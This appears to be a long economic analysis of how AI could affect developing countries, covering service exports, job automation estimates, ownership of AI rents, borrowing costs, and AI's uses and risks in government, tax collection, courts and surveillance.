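The two kinds of evidence may differ partly because of timing. A customer can stop hiring freelancers immediately, whereas a bank that has outsourced its call centre may be partway through a multi-year contract. If so, the fall on the freelance platform is an early warning for the larger firms. But this evidence comes from only one platform, and some of its customers may have gone elsewhere.

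Tadepalli writes that growth led by this kind of service export is "dead" and was overrated anyway, because the success of India and the Philippines never meant other countries could copy them. "Dead" is too strong for industries that still employ millions, but it may be about right for a country starting today. Such a country would have to win its first customers with simple calls and data entry, the work that AI does most cheaply.

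### How many jobs AI could take over

*AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank's announcement of its report on AI, gives separate estimates for automation, where AI does a job instead of the worker, and augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it.

| Countries | Jobs AI could automate | Jobs AI could augment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income | 4.5% | 16.2% | 20.7% |
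| High-income | 14.2% | 18.7% | 32.9% |

In the report's foreword, Indermit Gill puts the share of jobs that AI could automate at "less than a tenth" in developing economies and "more than a third" in rich ones. The first figure is consistent with the table, but the second is more than twice the table's 14.2%. The World Bank doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Gill counted all affected jobs in rich countries, including those AI would only augment, since that total is close to a third. He may instead have used a different cut-off. The World Bank counts only about the most exposed quarter of occupations as affected by AI, while researchers who count the top half get much larger shares. The table's figures are better to use because the report defines them.

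Developing countries have so many workers that even a small share of their jobs is a large number. If these shares hold for all workers, AI could automate roughly 130 million jobs in developing countries and 90 million in rich ones. These estimates cover what AI could technically do and don't predict what employers will do. So far, the World Bank finds that ChatGPT's effect on job advertisements in developing countries is too small to distinguish from zero.

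The harm could also arrive before the benefits. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* describes research by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization covering 135 countries. The research found that in developing countries, people whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many of those it could help lack a reliable connection. For example, a bank clerk in Nairobi may lose work to AI before a rural nurse can use it.

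The exposed jobs also matter out of proportion to their number. In Kenya, finance, information technology and professional services contributed 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to become regional centres for service exports, partly to employ educated young people who struggle to find formal work.

### Other ways to earn money and create jobs

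Rodrik now favours raising productivity in services sold within the country, such as shops and transport. Robots and chatbots in rich countries can't easily take this work, because the customers are local. Tadepalli objects that these services cannot grow far without manufacturing, since they depend on goods to transport and sell. A country could import those goods, but it would still need foreign currency to pay for them, so better shops and bus companies would raise incomes without replacing exports.

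The FII essay proposes that different industries provide the export earnings and the jobs that garment factories provided together. Farms, mines and plants that process local materials would use AI to produce more and earn foreign currency, but they would employ fewer people. Most new jobs would be in construction, health care, teaching, tourism and entertainment. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest farming, health care and tourism, as well as public works. The FII essay describes itself as a sketch, without a model to test whether the numbers add up.

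One difficulty is that many countries would sell the same things. Suppose AI helped every coffee-growing country harvest 20% more, and people drank only 0.5% more coffee for each 1% fall in price. The price would have to fall by about 31% to sell the whole crop, and growers' total revenue would drop by 17%. A country that adopted AI first would do well only until the others adopted it too.

Minerals have better prospects for a while, because data centres, batteries and power lines need a lot of copper, lithium and cobalt. In the long run, AI may help industries use less of them, as Korinek and Stiglitz fear. An automated mine would also employ few people, so the benefit to everyone else would depend on how the government taxed it and spent the money.

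Much of the new employment described in the FII essay depends on that money too. The essay cites a forecast that Africa will be short of 6.1 million health workers by 2030. Filling every post would greatly help patients, but the IMF estimates that sub-Saharan Africa needs up to 15 million new jobs a year. Governments would also have to pay most of the nurses and teachers out of taxes. Construction could employ far more people, because African cities are growing quickly and every building site is different, which makes the work hard to automate.

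Tourism is the closest substitute for a garment industry, because it earns foreign currency and employs many people without much education. Visitors also have to come to the country to spend their money. Africa received only about 5% of the world's international tourists in 2024, so it has room to grow, particularly if AI makes people in rich countries richer or gives them more free time. But war or an epidemic can empty hotels within weeks, and few large countries could support themselves mainly through tourism.

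Film and music are harder to rely on. The FII essay credits Nigeria's film industry with over a million jobs and $1.4 billion of GDP, or about $1,400 a worker. AI tools will let Lagos studios make better films for less, but they will do the same for every other studio.

### If robots remain poor at physical work

The threat to factory exports depends much more on robots than on chatbots. The World Bank estimates that AI could affect about 25% of jobs in developing countries by 2035 if it improves moderately, and more than half if it can also do manual work.

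If AI became excellent at office work but robots still couldn't sew clothes, cheap labour might become more valuable. Software and legal advice would cost almost nothing, so people in rich countries would have more to spend on clothes, furniture and holidays. AI could also supply some of the engineers and production managers that a new factory in Ethiopia lacks. The Philippines and India would still lose office work, but Ethiopia and Viet Nam, whose export jobs are among the least exposed to AI, could gain.

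Poor countries would not get all the extra physical work. Much of it, such as building houses and looking after old people, has to happen where the customer lives. Workers from poor countries could do it only by migrating, and rich countries may not let many more of them in. Office workers there who lost their jobs to AI might also demand tariffs to protect the remaining factory jobs.

Even a delay in the arrival of good robots would help. Viet Nam's income per person roughly doubled, after inflation, in the 15 years to 2024, led by manufactured exports. A country that starts exporting clothes now might do as well if robots that can sew are still 15 years away, and by then it would have some savings to buy them.

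## Who owns the machines and who can borrow to buy them

If machines do more of the world's work, more of its income will go to their owners. AI rents are the income from owning AI models, chips, data centres and AI-run robots. Few of these owners live in poor countries. Those countries could buy their own machines, but most would have to borrow, and the AI boom may already be making loans more expensive.

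### Equal wages, unequal rents

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What will AI do to global inequality* uses the Heckscher-Ohlin model, in which countries export goods that rely on the resources they have most of. Bangladesh has many workers without much formal education and exports T-shirts, while Taiwan has many engineers and exports microchips. The essay divides the world into a North with many educated workers and a South with few. Both regions sell at the same world prices, so in theory engineers earn the same in both, as do garment workers, and the North is richer only because more of its workers are educated.

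In this model, AI replaces educated workers but not physical workers. Educated labour becomes abundant, so its wage falls. Physical workers earn more because cheap design, accounting and legal advice make their work more valuable. In the extreme case, everyone earns the same wage, and the wage gap between the regions disappears.

The rents have the opposite effect. The essay assumes that the North owns 80% of them. With four southerners to every northerner, the remaining 20% is split among four times as many people, so a northerner receives 16 times as much as a southerner.

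The table illustrates this with invented wages. Before AI, educated workers earn $20,000 and others earn $5,000. 60% of northerners are educated, compared with 10% of southerners. After AI, every worker earns $7,500, and AI rents come to $50,000 for every five people in the world.

| Average per person | North | South | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage before AI | $14,000 | $6,500 | 2.2 |
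| Wage after AI | $7,500 | $7,500 | 1 |
| AI rents | $40,000 | $2,500 | 16 |
| Total income after AI | $47,500 | $10,000 | 4.8 |

Southerners end up about 50% richer, but the income gap more than doubles. Northerners who own no part of AI lose nearly half their income on average.

### How much the South would need to own

If the South owned 80% of the rents, everyone would receive the same amount and the gap would close. A smaller share would keep it from widening. The essay puts that threshold at around two-thirds, but the figure depends heavily on how unequal the two regions are to begin with. This table uses the same population ratio and assumes that wages have fully converged.

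| Starting income gap | Share of rents the South needs if rents are half of world income | Share it needs if rents are nearly all of world income |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 53% | 67% |
| 4-fold | 20% | 50% |
| 8-fold | None | 33% |
| 16-fold | None | 20% |

When nearly all income comes from rents, the South must own a share of them equal to its previous share of world income to avoid losing ground. A threshold of two-thirds is therefore right only if the North starts out about twice as rich per person. At market exchange rates, advanced economies are about eight times as rich per person as developing ones, so a threshold of one-third would be closer.

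The "none" entries are too optimistic, because they hold only if wages become equal. Education explains only about half of the income differences between countries, and AI would not remove the bad roads and power cuts behind much of the rest. If rents made up half of world income and northern wages stayed at three times southern wages, a South that started eight times poorer would need about 10% of the rents.

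### What the model leaves out

The model has no growth or saving, so it can't show what happens when owners reinvest their rents. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that saving by the rich widens income gaps only if machines can readily replace workers. Otherwise, extra machines make workers relatively scarcer and raise their pay. If machines can replace nearly everyone, gaps in ownership can compound. Suppose AI capital earns 10% a year, and the North reinvests 30% of those earnings while the South, which has more urgent uses for the money, reinvests 10%. Northern holdings then grow by 3% a year and southern ones by 1%, so the ratio between them doubles about every 35 years.

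AI might also raise educated workers' pay by making them more productive. Wages would then diverge along with rents, and the South would need to own more of the machines.

Of the omitted factors, competition gives the most reason for hope. If several companies sell equally good AI, the price falls towards the cost of running it, and most of the benefit goes to users wherever they live. The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* similarly argues that countries can gain without their own AI laboratories or chip factories, provided their workers have electricity, a cheap computer and the internet.

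So far, users seem to get most of the value from AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates that AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, which is 27 times the annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July. That ratio overstates users' share, since other companies also sell AI and people don't turn every saved hour into output. Users are concentrated in richer countries.

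Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI markets to be winner-takes-all, which would leave the profits with a few companies in rich countries. The sharp fall in the price of AI suggests that this hasn't happened among model developers. But even when models are cheap, suppliers of something scarce can make large profits. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, keeps more than 70 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs.

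### Who owns AI now

Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI systems it tracked, and China about 15%. Oxford University researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries that year, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that rented computing power to other organisations. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

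The Effective Altruism Forum essay puts the South's share of AI capital in the low single digits, in percent. This can be right only if the South excludes China. If the share were 3%, the average northerner would receive about 130 times as much rent from AI capital as the average southerner. Counting China raises the South's average but doesn't increase the rent that Malawi receives.

The location of a data centre matters less than who owns it. A foreign owner pays the host country for land and electricity, and those payments hardly change if the AI becomes more valuable. The host can tax the building, though. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* points out that countries with advanced chips on their soil have legal authority over them, while the rest must rent. (*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI instead.)

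People in poor countries can also own shares in foreign AI companies, but few do. Foreigners hold roughly a fifth of American shares, and most of them live in Europe, Canada or Japan. The South African media company Naspers is a large exception. In 2001 it paid about $32 million for nearly half of Tencent, then a small Chinese start-up and now a leading AI developer. By 2025 the Naspers group still held almost a quarter of Tencent, a stake worth more than $100 billion. That gain was mostly luck, and no government could plan on repeating it.

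Domestic ownership wouldn't guarantee that most citizens benefit. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the rent from foreign-owned AI leaves the country as a licence fee. With domestic owners, the rent stays but goes to a few rich households, so inequality within the country is higher. A 5% wealth tax lowers inequality to about the level under foreign ownership, because the government can tax resident owners.

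### What higher interest rates would cost

Tadepalli considers AI-embodying capital, meaning machines such as self-driving tractors and crop-spraying drones, the most promising source of growth for poor countries. A government can import a tractor in months, while educating a child can take 15 years, but paying for the tractor is difficult. Tadepalli also fears that AI investment will push up interest rates and trigger a debt crisis in poorer countries, but admits to struggling with international macroeconomics.

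If data centres earn high returns, their builders can offer lenders higher interest rates, and other borrowers have to match them. Poor countries' governments that borrow in dollars pay roughly the interest rate on US government bonds plus a spread, an extra charge for the risk that they won't repay. When American rates rise, these governments pay more even if nothing has changed at home.

Take a government with debt equal to 60% of GDP. If interest rates rise by 2 percentage points, its yearly interest bill eventually rises by

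2% × 60% = 1.2% of GDP

The increase comes gradually, because old loans keep their old rates until the government refinances them. If a sixth of the debt falls due each year, the extra interest is 0.2% of GDP in the first year and reaches 1.2% in the sixth. A government that collects 15% of GDP in revenue would then spend 8% of that revenue on the extra interest. Poorer economies already spend 9.5% of their revenue on servicing debt, according to Век's *ИИ-бум вытесняет развивающиеся страны с рынков капитала* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg report.

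The poorest countries are partly protected, because much of their debt consists of cheap, fixed-rate loans from lenders such as the World Bank. If half of the debt were like this, the extra cost would be 0.6% of GDP instead of 1.2%. Faster growth would also help by shrinking the debt relative to the economy, but the IMF's high-adoption scenario adds only about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in sub-Saharan Africa, which would offset a fifth of the 1.2%.

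For a business buying machines, the increase in rates matters less than whether it can get a loan at all. Many small firms in Africa can't get a ten-year loan at any interest rate. For a firm that can, an increase from 10% to 12% raises the yearly payment on a $100,000 robot from about $16,300 to $17,700. If the price of robots halves every three years, waiting about four months to buy offsets that increase.

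*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models how AI affects whole economies. In the model, advanced economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. Poorer economies adopt it later, and the first effect on them is a higher cost of capital, which slows their growth. The resulting divergence is temporary but may last a long time. Reforms that raise productivity and skills lead to earlier adoption.

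### Borrowing costs in 2026

Interest rates have risen sharply this year. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, the return they offer a buyer, passed 5% in September and reached its highest level in 24 years, according to *IMF提示，主权债券收益率急剧上升成全球金融稳定最突出新兴风险* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The site's *美国银行策略师称AI基建债务融资热潮令科技巨头与政府争资，推高发展中国家借款成本* (2026) reports that yields on emerging markets' dollar bonds rose by nearly a percentage point between July and mid-October. Over that period their governments sold $45 billion of bonds abroad, half as much as a year earlier. Bank of America strategists partly blame competition from technology companies that are borrowing to build AI infrastructure.

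AI companies are borrowing heavily. The largest cloud-computing companies' share of new investment-grade bonds worldwide has risen from under 1% in 2024 to 10%. But the war with Iran has also raised energy prices and inflation, and central banks have responded by raising rates. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by two IMF officials (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), attributes the rise in bond yields to inflation, worries about government finances and, in some countries, strong growth. Marc Seidner of the investment firm PIMCO says AI debt is now large enough to compete with governments for investors' money but is not yet the main reason for higher yields, according to 凤凰网's *IMF发出最严重警告* (2026).

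The best attempt to isolate AI's effect on US Treasury yields comes from AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies. Its study, described in Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), covers 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle since 2023. The ten-year US yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more on days when one of these companies announced new bonds than on other days. Expected inflation hardly moved, which suggests that investors were reacting to the supply of bonds and the scale of AI investment.

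Fourteen such increases would add up to about half a percentage point if they all lasted, but other research suggests that they fade quickly. The increases may also understate the effect, because investors often anticipate large deals. The study can't detect a slower rise in rates as investors come to expect years of heavy AI spending.

*从美国到欧洲，AI融资热下暗藏“债券过剩”风险？* (冯, 2026) reports an Oxford Economics scenario in which AI is responsible for a third of the rise in yields since February. In that scenario, American GDP would be about 0.1% lower, and in countries where AI adds little to growth, higher borrowing costs could cancel out a good part of the gain. If AI also caused a third of the one-point rise in emerging-market yields, a government with debt of 60% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 0.2% of GDP a year in interest. This would hurt, but it would not cause a crisis in a country with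 sound finances.

The IMF judged in 2025 that about half of low-income countries were already in debt distress (struggling to pay) or at high risk of it. Investors are nonetheless fairly calm about lending to developing countries. Vamvakidis and Wu note that the extra interest these countries pay compared with advanced economies is still small. DevelopmentAid's *OECD: record global borrowing masks growing debt market fragility* reports that emerging-market governments borrowed $4 trillion in 2025, and the fall in foreign bond sales is tiny by comparison. But most of that borrowing is at home, and a country needs foreign currency to buy foreign machines.

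Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect much worse. They compare AI borrowing to the interest-rate shock of the early 1980s, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI争抢全球资金，40国违约的一幕可能重演*. The US central bank raised rates to nearly 20% to stop inflation, Mexico ran out of dollars in 1982, and about 40 countries eventually failed to pay their debts. Latin America took more than a decade to recover. But many of those debts were bank loans whose interest rates rose automatically with American ones. Governments now owe more in fixed-rate bonds, which gives them a few years to adjust, and rates have risen much less so far.

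### Whether capital could flow to poor countries instead

Investors send less money to poor countries than textbook theory predicts, given that capital should earn more where it is scarce. In 1990 the economist Robert Lucas calculated that if India and the United States had differed only in how much capital they had, investment would have earned 58 times as much in India as in the United States, and investors would have rushed there. Lucas thought differences in skills explained much of why they didn't, and others point to political risk and weak courts.

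AI could bring investment closer to what the theory predicts by supplying skills that foreign companies can't hire in poor countries. But automation also weakens the reason to invest there. Lucas's figure assumes that capital receives 40% of income. If machines did most of the work and capital received 80%, the same calculation would give a return in India only about twice that in America, because extra machines would no longer run short of workers. A small risk of war or expropriation could then outweigh the higher return.

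Emerging markets have received close to $4 trillion in foreign money since the 2008 financial crisis, according to George (2026) in *IMF warns emerging markets face rising hot money risk*. AI companies are seeking more than that. Bloomberg's analysts expect large cloud companies to invest almost $4.5 trillion in AI infrastructure over the next three years alone, according to 董 in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*.

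About 80% of foreign money in emerging-market debt now comes from hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and similar investors, which can sell quickly. Their share has doubled in 20 years. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) says recent inflows have favoured debt over foreign direct investment, in which a company builds or buys a business abroad. Direct investment is better suited to bringing in machines, because the foreign company usually brings people who can run them, and because in a bad year it loses money along with the host country instead of demanding repayment.

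The end of the AI boom might not make borrowing easier. AI companies would need fewer loans, but investors who had lost money on those companies might raise cash by selling their other risky bonds, including those of poor countries. A government that had borrowed heavily to import robots would then have to refinance its debt just as lenders were pulling out.

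## Governments and institutions

Most of the technology that made rich countries rich is no longer secret. Many countries have been able to buy turbines, vaccines and textbooks from abroad for generations and are still poor. Many economists conclude that how a country is governed matters more than which technology it can get. If they are right, AI will do little for incomes in badly governed countries unless it also improves their governments, and it could make those governments worse.

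### Institutions and income

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for the best-known version of this argument. They define institutions as the written and unwritten rules that govern political and economic life. Inclusive institutions protect most people's property and limit what the powerful can take from them, while extractive institutions let a small elite live off everyone else. A farmer who expects officials to seize the harvest has little reason to buy better seed, and an elite may block new industries that could create rivals.

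Rich countries have better institutions, but perhaps only because they can afford them. To find out whether the wealth or the institutions came first, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson studied 64 former colonies in a 2001 paper. They argued that Europeans settled where they could survive and brought property rights with them, but elsewhere set up governments to extract gold, crops and labour. They found that former colonies where disease killed more settlers have weaker property rights and lower incomes today. In a second study, they found that many regions that were rich in 1500 are now poor, which is hard to explain by climate or location. Rethink Priorities also cites evidence from Peru, where districts that had to send men to the colonial mines remain poorer than others.

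The main criticism concerns the data on settler deaths. The economist David Albouy found that 36 of the 64 countries had no death rates of their own, so the three economists had assigned them rates from other countries. Some rates came from soldiers on campaign, who die more often than soldiers in barracks. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between settler deaths and institutions became too weak to support the conclusion. The three economists replied that the link holds if they limit the influence of the most extreme death rates.

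Another objection, from Edward Glaeser and colleagues, is that settlers brought their education as well as their institutions. They pointed out that several poor countries, such as South Korea, grew rich under dictators who chose good policies, and later became more democratic. But North Korea, which had much the same culture and history until 1945, is now far poorer than the South. Institutions clearly matter a great deal, but the colonial data can't show how much of today's income gap they explain.

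### AI and tax collection

A government also needs state capacity, the ability to do what it sets out to do. Rethink Priorities divides this into raising taxes, enforcing contracts and property rights, and carrying out policy. Weakness in one area spreads to the others. For example, a government that can't collect taxes can't pay its judges or nurses.

Taxing property is hard in Dakar, Senegal, because most rental agreements are informal and nobody has reliable records of prices. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) tested two ways of valuing more than 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods. In half of the neighbourhoods, chosen at random, officials used their own judgement. In the other half, an algorithm estimated values from satellite images and details that officials recorded. The researchers compared both sets of values with professional valuations of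 2,289 properties.

The algorithm reduced the average error by 45%. A version that ignored the officials' details reduced it more, by 56%, because some of those details were wrong. Officials had undervalued expensive homes so badly that the most valuable fifth of properties faced a tax rate of 1.7%, compared with 3.8% for the least valuable fifth. The second algorithm raised the rate for the most valuable fifth to 6.6%, closer to the 8.6% the law requires. Officials also undervalued expensive homes when they saw only photographs and had nothing to gain, so the cause was probably ignorance rather than bribery.

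Each dollar spent on valuation brought in $35 of tax with the second algorithm, compared with $8.50 when officials used their judgement. But the sums are small. The Dakar region collected $10.9 million in property tax in 2022, about 7% of what it could have raised. Collecting the rest would bring in roughly half a percent of Senegal's GDP, but most of that depends on persuading owners to pay, and only 9% of owners in the areas studied did so.

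Another experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a year in which inspectors chose half of the country's tax audits and an algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits found 47% less tax evasion and did not reduce corruption. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. Hidden income, unlike a large house, doesn't show up in satellite photographs, and experienced inspectors may know which firms are cheating.

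Even accurate predictions may not lead to action. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained a model on tax returns from an Indian state to find fake firms. Inspectors visited the firms it flagged and confirmed that it was accurate. But somebody still had to close the firms and pursue the people behind them, and this enforcement did not rise significantly.

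### Public purchasing and the courts

Brazil has for years used an AI tool called ALICE to check government purchases for signs of fraud. It collects tenders every day and flags suspicious ones for auditors (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022). By 2022, Brazil's comptroller had suspended purchases worth more than 9.7 billion reais (about $1.9 billion) after such warnings. That total isn't the amount saved, because an agency can correct a suspended tender and go ahead with the purchase.

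Menezes (2022) found that Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which also uses ALICE, prevented about 291 million reais of improper spending between 2017 and 2020. Few officials faced penalties for fraud or corruption as a result, so other officials had little reason to be more honest. In *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), the court reports that a newer version made staff four times as productive in a pilot with eight organisations. This is the court's assessment of its own tool, and it measures auditors' output rather than corruption.

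Kenya's courts use an algorithm to help assign mediators to civil disputes, the World Bank reports in its chapter on public services. Since 2016 the courts have sent some of these disputes to mediators, who try to settle them without a trial. Court officers used to telephone mediators and keep records in spreadsheets, and finding one could take ten days. Now the algorithm suggests a mediator at once, an officer approves the choice, and most cases have a mediator within a day. The World Bank expects the algorithm to raise the share of cases settled by up to 8%.

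The 8% comes from a computer simulation in *SMaRT*, by Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues (2026). The simulation assumes that the algorithm is given an exact measure of how good each mediator is from the start. The 8% is the gain over a simpler algorithm, not over the courts' old method. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Overload is the number of cases a mediator has above the preferred limit of three, added up over every day of the year.

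| How the case is assigned | Knowledge of mediators' skill | Cases settled | Overload per mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the least busy mediator | Not used | 46.8% | 0.1 |
| Simpler algorithm | Perfect | 57.1% | 0.3 |
| New algorithm | Perfect | 61.7% | 52 |
| Simpler algorithm | Learned from past cases | 49.0% | 0.3 |
| New algorithm | Learned from past cases | 49.4% | 9 |

In practice the courts have to learn who the good mediators are, so the last two rows are more realistic. Farabi and colleagues note that the old manual method did barely better than assigning mediators in turn. If the manual method settled about as many cases as choosing the least busy mediator, the new algorithm would raise the settlement rate by 2.6 percentage points, or 260 more settlements a year among roughly 10,000 cases. The simpler algorithm would achieve almost all of that gain. In February 2026 the researchers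 were still planning a randomised trial.

This improvement is useful and costs very little, but it doesn't solve the harder problems of justice. According to Lu, one of the researchers, 58% of mediated disputes in Kenya still return to court, where a trial can take years. Choosing better mediators also can't make a powerful defendant obey a judgment.

### Finding people who need help

Carrying out policy often requires identifying the people it is meant to help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used phone records and satellite images to decide who should get emergency cash. The original study found that this method missed 4–21% fewer poor people. The World Bank reports the reduction as "421 percent", which is impossible, probably because it dropped the dash.

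A similar method worked poorly in Bangladesh. Phone records identified only 32% of the poorest households, while a survey of people's possessions identified 52%. Handing out the money at random would have reached 21%.

People need a way to object when automated government systems fail. Between 2015 and 2019, a system in the Netherlands wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, and some lost their jobs or went bankrupt. A parliamentary inquiry exposed the failure, and the government resigned in 2021. A similar system might keep running in a country where parliament and the press are too weak to expose it.

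### Cheaper surveillance

Some governments in East Asia offered their citizens rising living standards in exchange for staying out of politics. Rethink Priorities fears that AI could make control so cheap that rulers no longer need to offer higher living standards in return. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Facial recognition can now pick out protesters in a crowd, and a language model can read millions of private messages.

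At least 75 countries were using AI surveillance by 2019, according to a Carnegie Endowment index that the World Bank cites. That count is a poor measure of repression, because many of the countries were democracies using the technology for ordinary policing. A more informative finding, also reported by the World Bank, is that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import the technology, especially after unrest, and that less unrest follows. The cameras may not account for all of the decline, because governments that buy them after a protest may also hire more police.

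Governments can find it cheaper to control what people believe than to arrest them. By 2023, at least 47 governments were using commentators to manipulate online discussion, and generative AI can do much of that work at almost no cost.

The effect on growth is less certain. China has one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, but its government tries hard to raise incomes. The economic damage may come mainly when a government makes a serious mistake. Rulers learn from protests and honest reporting that a policy is failing, and they come under pressure to change it. If people are too frightened to complain, a bad policy can last much longer.

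### Minerals that AI needs

Some of the largest deposits of minerals needed for AI, such as cobalt and rare earths (a group of metals used in strong magnets), are in badly governed countries. A ruler who controls mining revenue can use it to pay for soldiers and political favours, and so has less need for taxes or public support. Resource-rich countries tend to have slow growth and bad government, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

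The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines over 70% of the world's cobalt, but nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. At $25,000 a tonne, its output of around 220,000 tonnes a year would be worth $5.5 billion, or about $50 per person. That is too little to make the country rich, but enough to enrich a few hundred officials and commanders. AI accounts for only a small part of the demand, since most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones.

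Rethink Priorities reports that unregulated rare-earth mining in Myanmar boomed after the army seized power in 2021. Chinese buyers paid militias allied with the army, and the money helped finance the regime. In late 2024 a rebel force, the Kachin Independence Army, captured the main mining area and began taxing the trade. Most of these metals go into motors for electric cars and wind turbines. Robots need similar motors, so a robot boom would make the mines more valuable to whoever controls them.

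Some countries avoid the harm that mineral wealth can do. Botswana was among the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, and diamonds helped make it one of the fastest-growing for decades. Botswana had elections and fairly honest officials before most of the diamond money arrived.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could affect governments the way oil does. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated, healthy workers produce more and pay more tax. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear, and people who could no longer strike or withhold taxes would find it harder to demand anything. Tadepalli gives the example of a fifteenth-century autocrat who can't jail all the peasants because somebody has to farm the fields, but who could if the farms were autonomous.

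Oil states are the nearest test, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource that needs few workers. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 a person a year from oil between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and each had an autocrat who stayed in power for decades. By 2010, Oman had cut deaths among young children from 159 per 1,000 births to 9, while the figure in Equatorial Guinea was still 109.

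Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt could overthrow them. Oman's sultan was fighting a left-wing rebellion when he began to spend heavily on public services. Norway, by contrast, shared its oil wealth because it had been a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Its national oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each resident.

People can do well under a government that doesn't need their work if they have some other power over it. Drago and Laine accept this but think that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless, which would leave democracy as the only dependable protection. Oman's history isn't evidence against their view, because its rebels faced ordinary soldiers.

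The theory probably exaggerates how much the need for workers leads rulers to invest in people. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that many governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. Many poor countries also have terrible schools today, even though their economies depend almost entirely on human labour.

Tadepalli fears that governments in the poorest countries could abandon their citizens completely, but is not worried about rich countries, where democracy is well established. Institutions in the poorest countries do offer the least protection, but low wages mean that robots will probably replace workers there last, and a ruler can't live off machines that foreigners own and other countries tax. The danger is more immediate where a ruler already has mines or oil fields and could automate them, because the revenue would continue without the workers.

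### Which constraints AI eases

Rethink Priorities concludes that AI helps most with disease, poor soil and unpredictable weather, which may not be the problems holding poor countries back. If bad government or the lack of an export industry keeps incomes low whatever else improves, people could become healthier without their country catching up with richer ones. For the optimists to be right, geography would have to be the main obstacle, and AI must not make institutions much worse. Even then, poor countries would need manufacturing or something to replace it.

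One of the report's figures supports its doubts about geography. Average income in the tropics fell from about 70% of the level in temperate countries in 1820 to 25% in 1992, although the tropics were just as hot and remote in 1820. But the claim that institutions are the binding constraint rests partly on the disputed colonial evidence. The binding constraint surely also differs between countries, with malaria perhaps mattering more in one and corrupt courts in another.

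The strongest reply is that growth can improve institutions. Richer governments can pay officials properly, and large firms with bank accounts are easier to tax than street traders. South Korea and Taiwan both grew quickly under authoritarian governments and then became democracies. The wider evidence that growth leads to democracy is weaker. Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared found in 2008 that countries whose incomes grew more were no more likely to become democratic, after allowing for lasting differences between countries.

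Growth from automation may also do less for democracy than growth from factory labor did. After South Koreans forced their military government to accept free elections in 1987, a huge wave of strikes won workers higher pay and independent unions. The workers had this power because the country's exports depended on them. A country that grew equally fast with imported robots would have more money for courts and tax offices, but its workers would have much less power to demand them.

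Better information could help citizens hold governments to account, but it doesn't always do so. The World Bank describes an experiment in Mexico in which telling voters that their area had done badly during the pandemic increased support for the politicians in office. Adding a short message against political polarisation reversed the effect. In South Africa, people who received fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months became better at spotting false stories, especially if they were paid to read the fact-checks.

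In Ukraine, the campaign group Transparency International uses AI to search government tenders for irregularities and passes complaints to regulators and the police. It has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017, and the World Bank credits the project with helping to save billions of dollars. The group can do this because Ukraine publishes its tenders online, and citizens could not use the same software in this way where a government keeps its tenders secret.

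## What governments and donors could do

If AI brings very fast growth, adopting it one year sooner could be worth about $42.6 trillion to developing countries, on Coefficient Giving's figures. But none of that money is available in advance, and in many developing economies up to 80% of public spending goes on wages and debt service, according to DT Next's *Two speed AI*. A government that pays for an AI programme therefore usually has to give up something else. The main proposals differ widely in cost and in how much money they would waste if AI proved less powerful than expected.

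### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank recommends that countries take up AI in three stages: first adopting existing tools, then adapting them to local languages, laws and conditions, and finally advancing AI by building leading models and the data centres to run them. Each stage takes more money and skill than the one before. The bank expects adapting AI to bring most developing countries the largest benefits, and thinks few can realistically advance it in the near future.

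Small AI tools cost little, but they depend on electricity, internet access and basic schooling, which are expensive. The bank wants governments to keep investing in these, which would be worthwhile even without AI. Improving the reliability of a phone app for community health workers in Mali more than doubled their chance of completing the minimum expected number of home visits.

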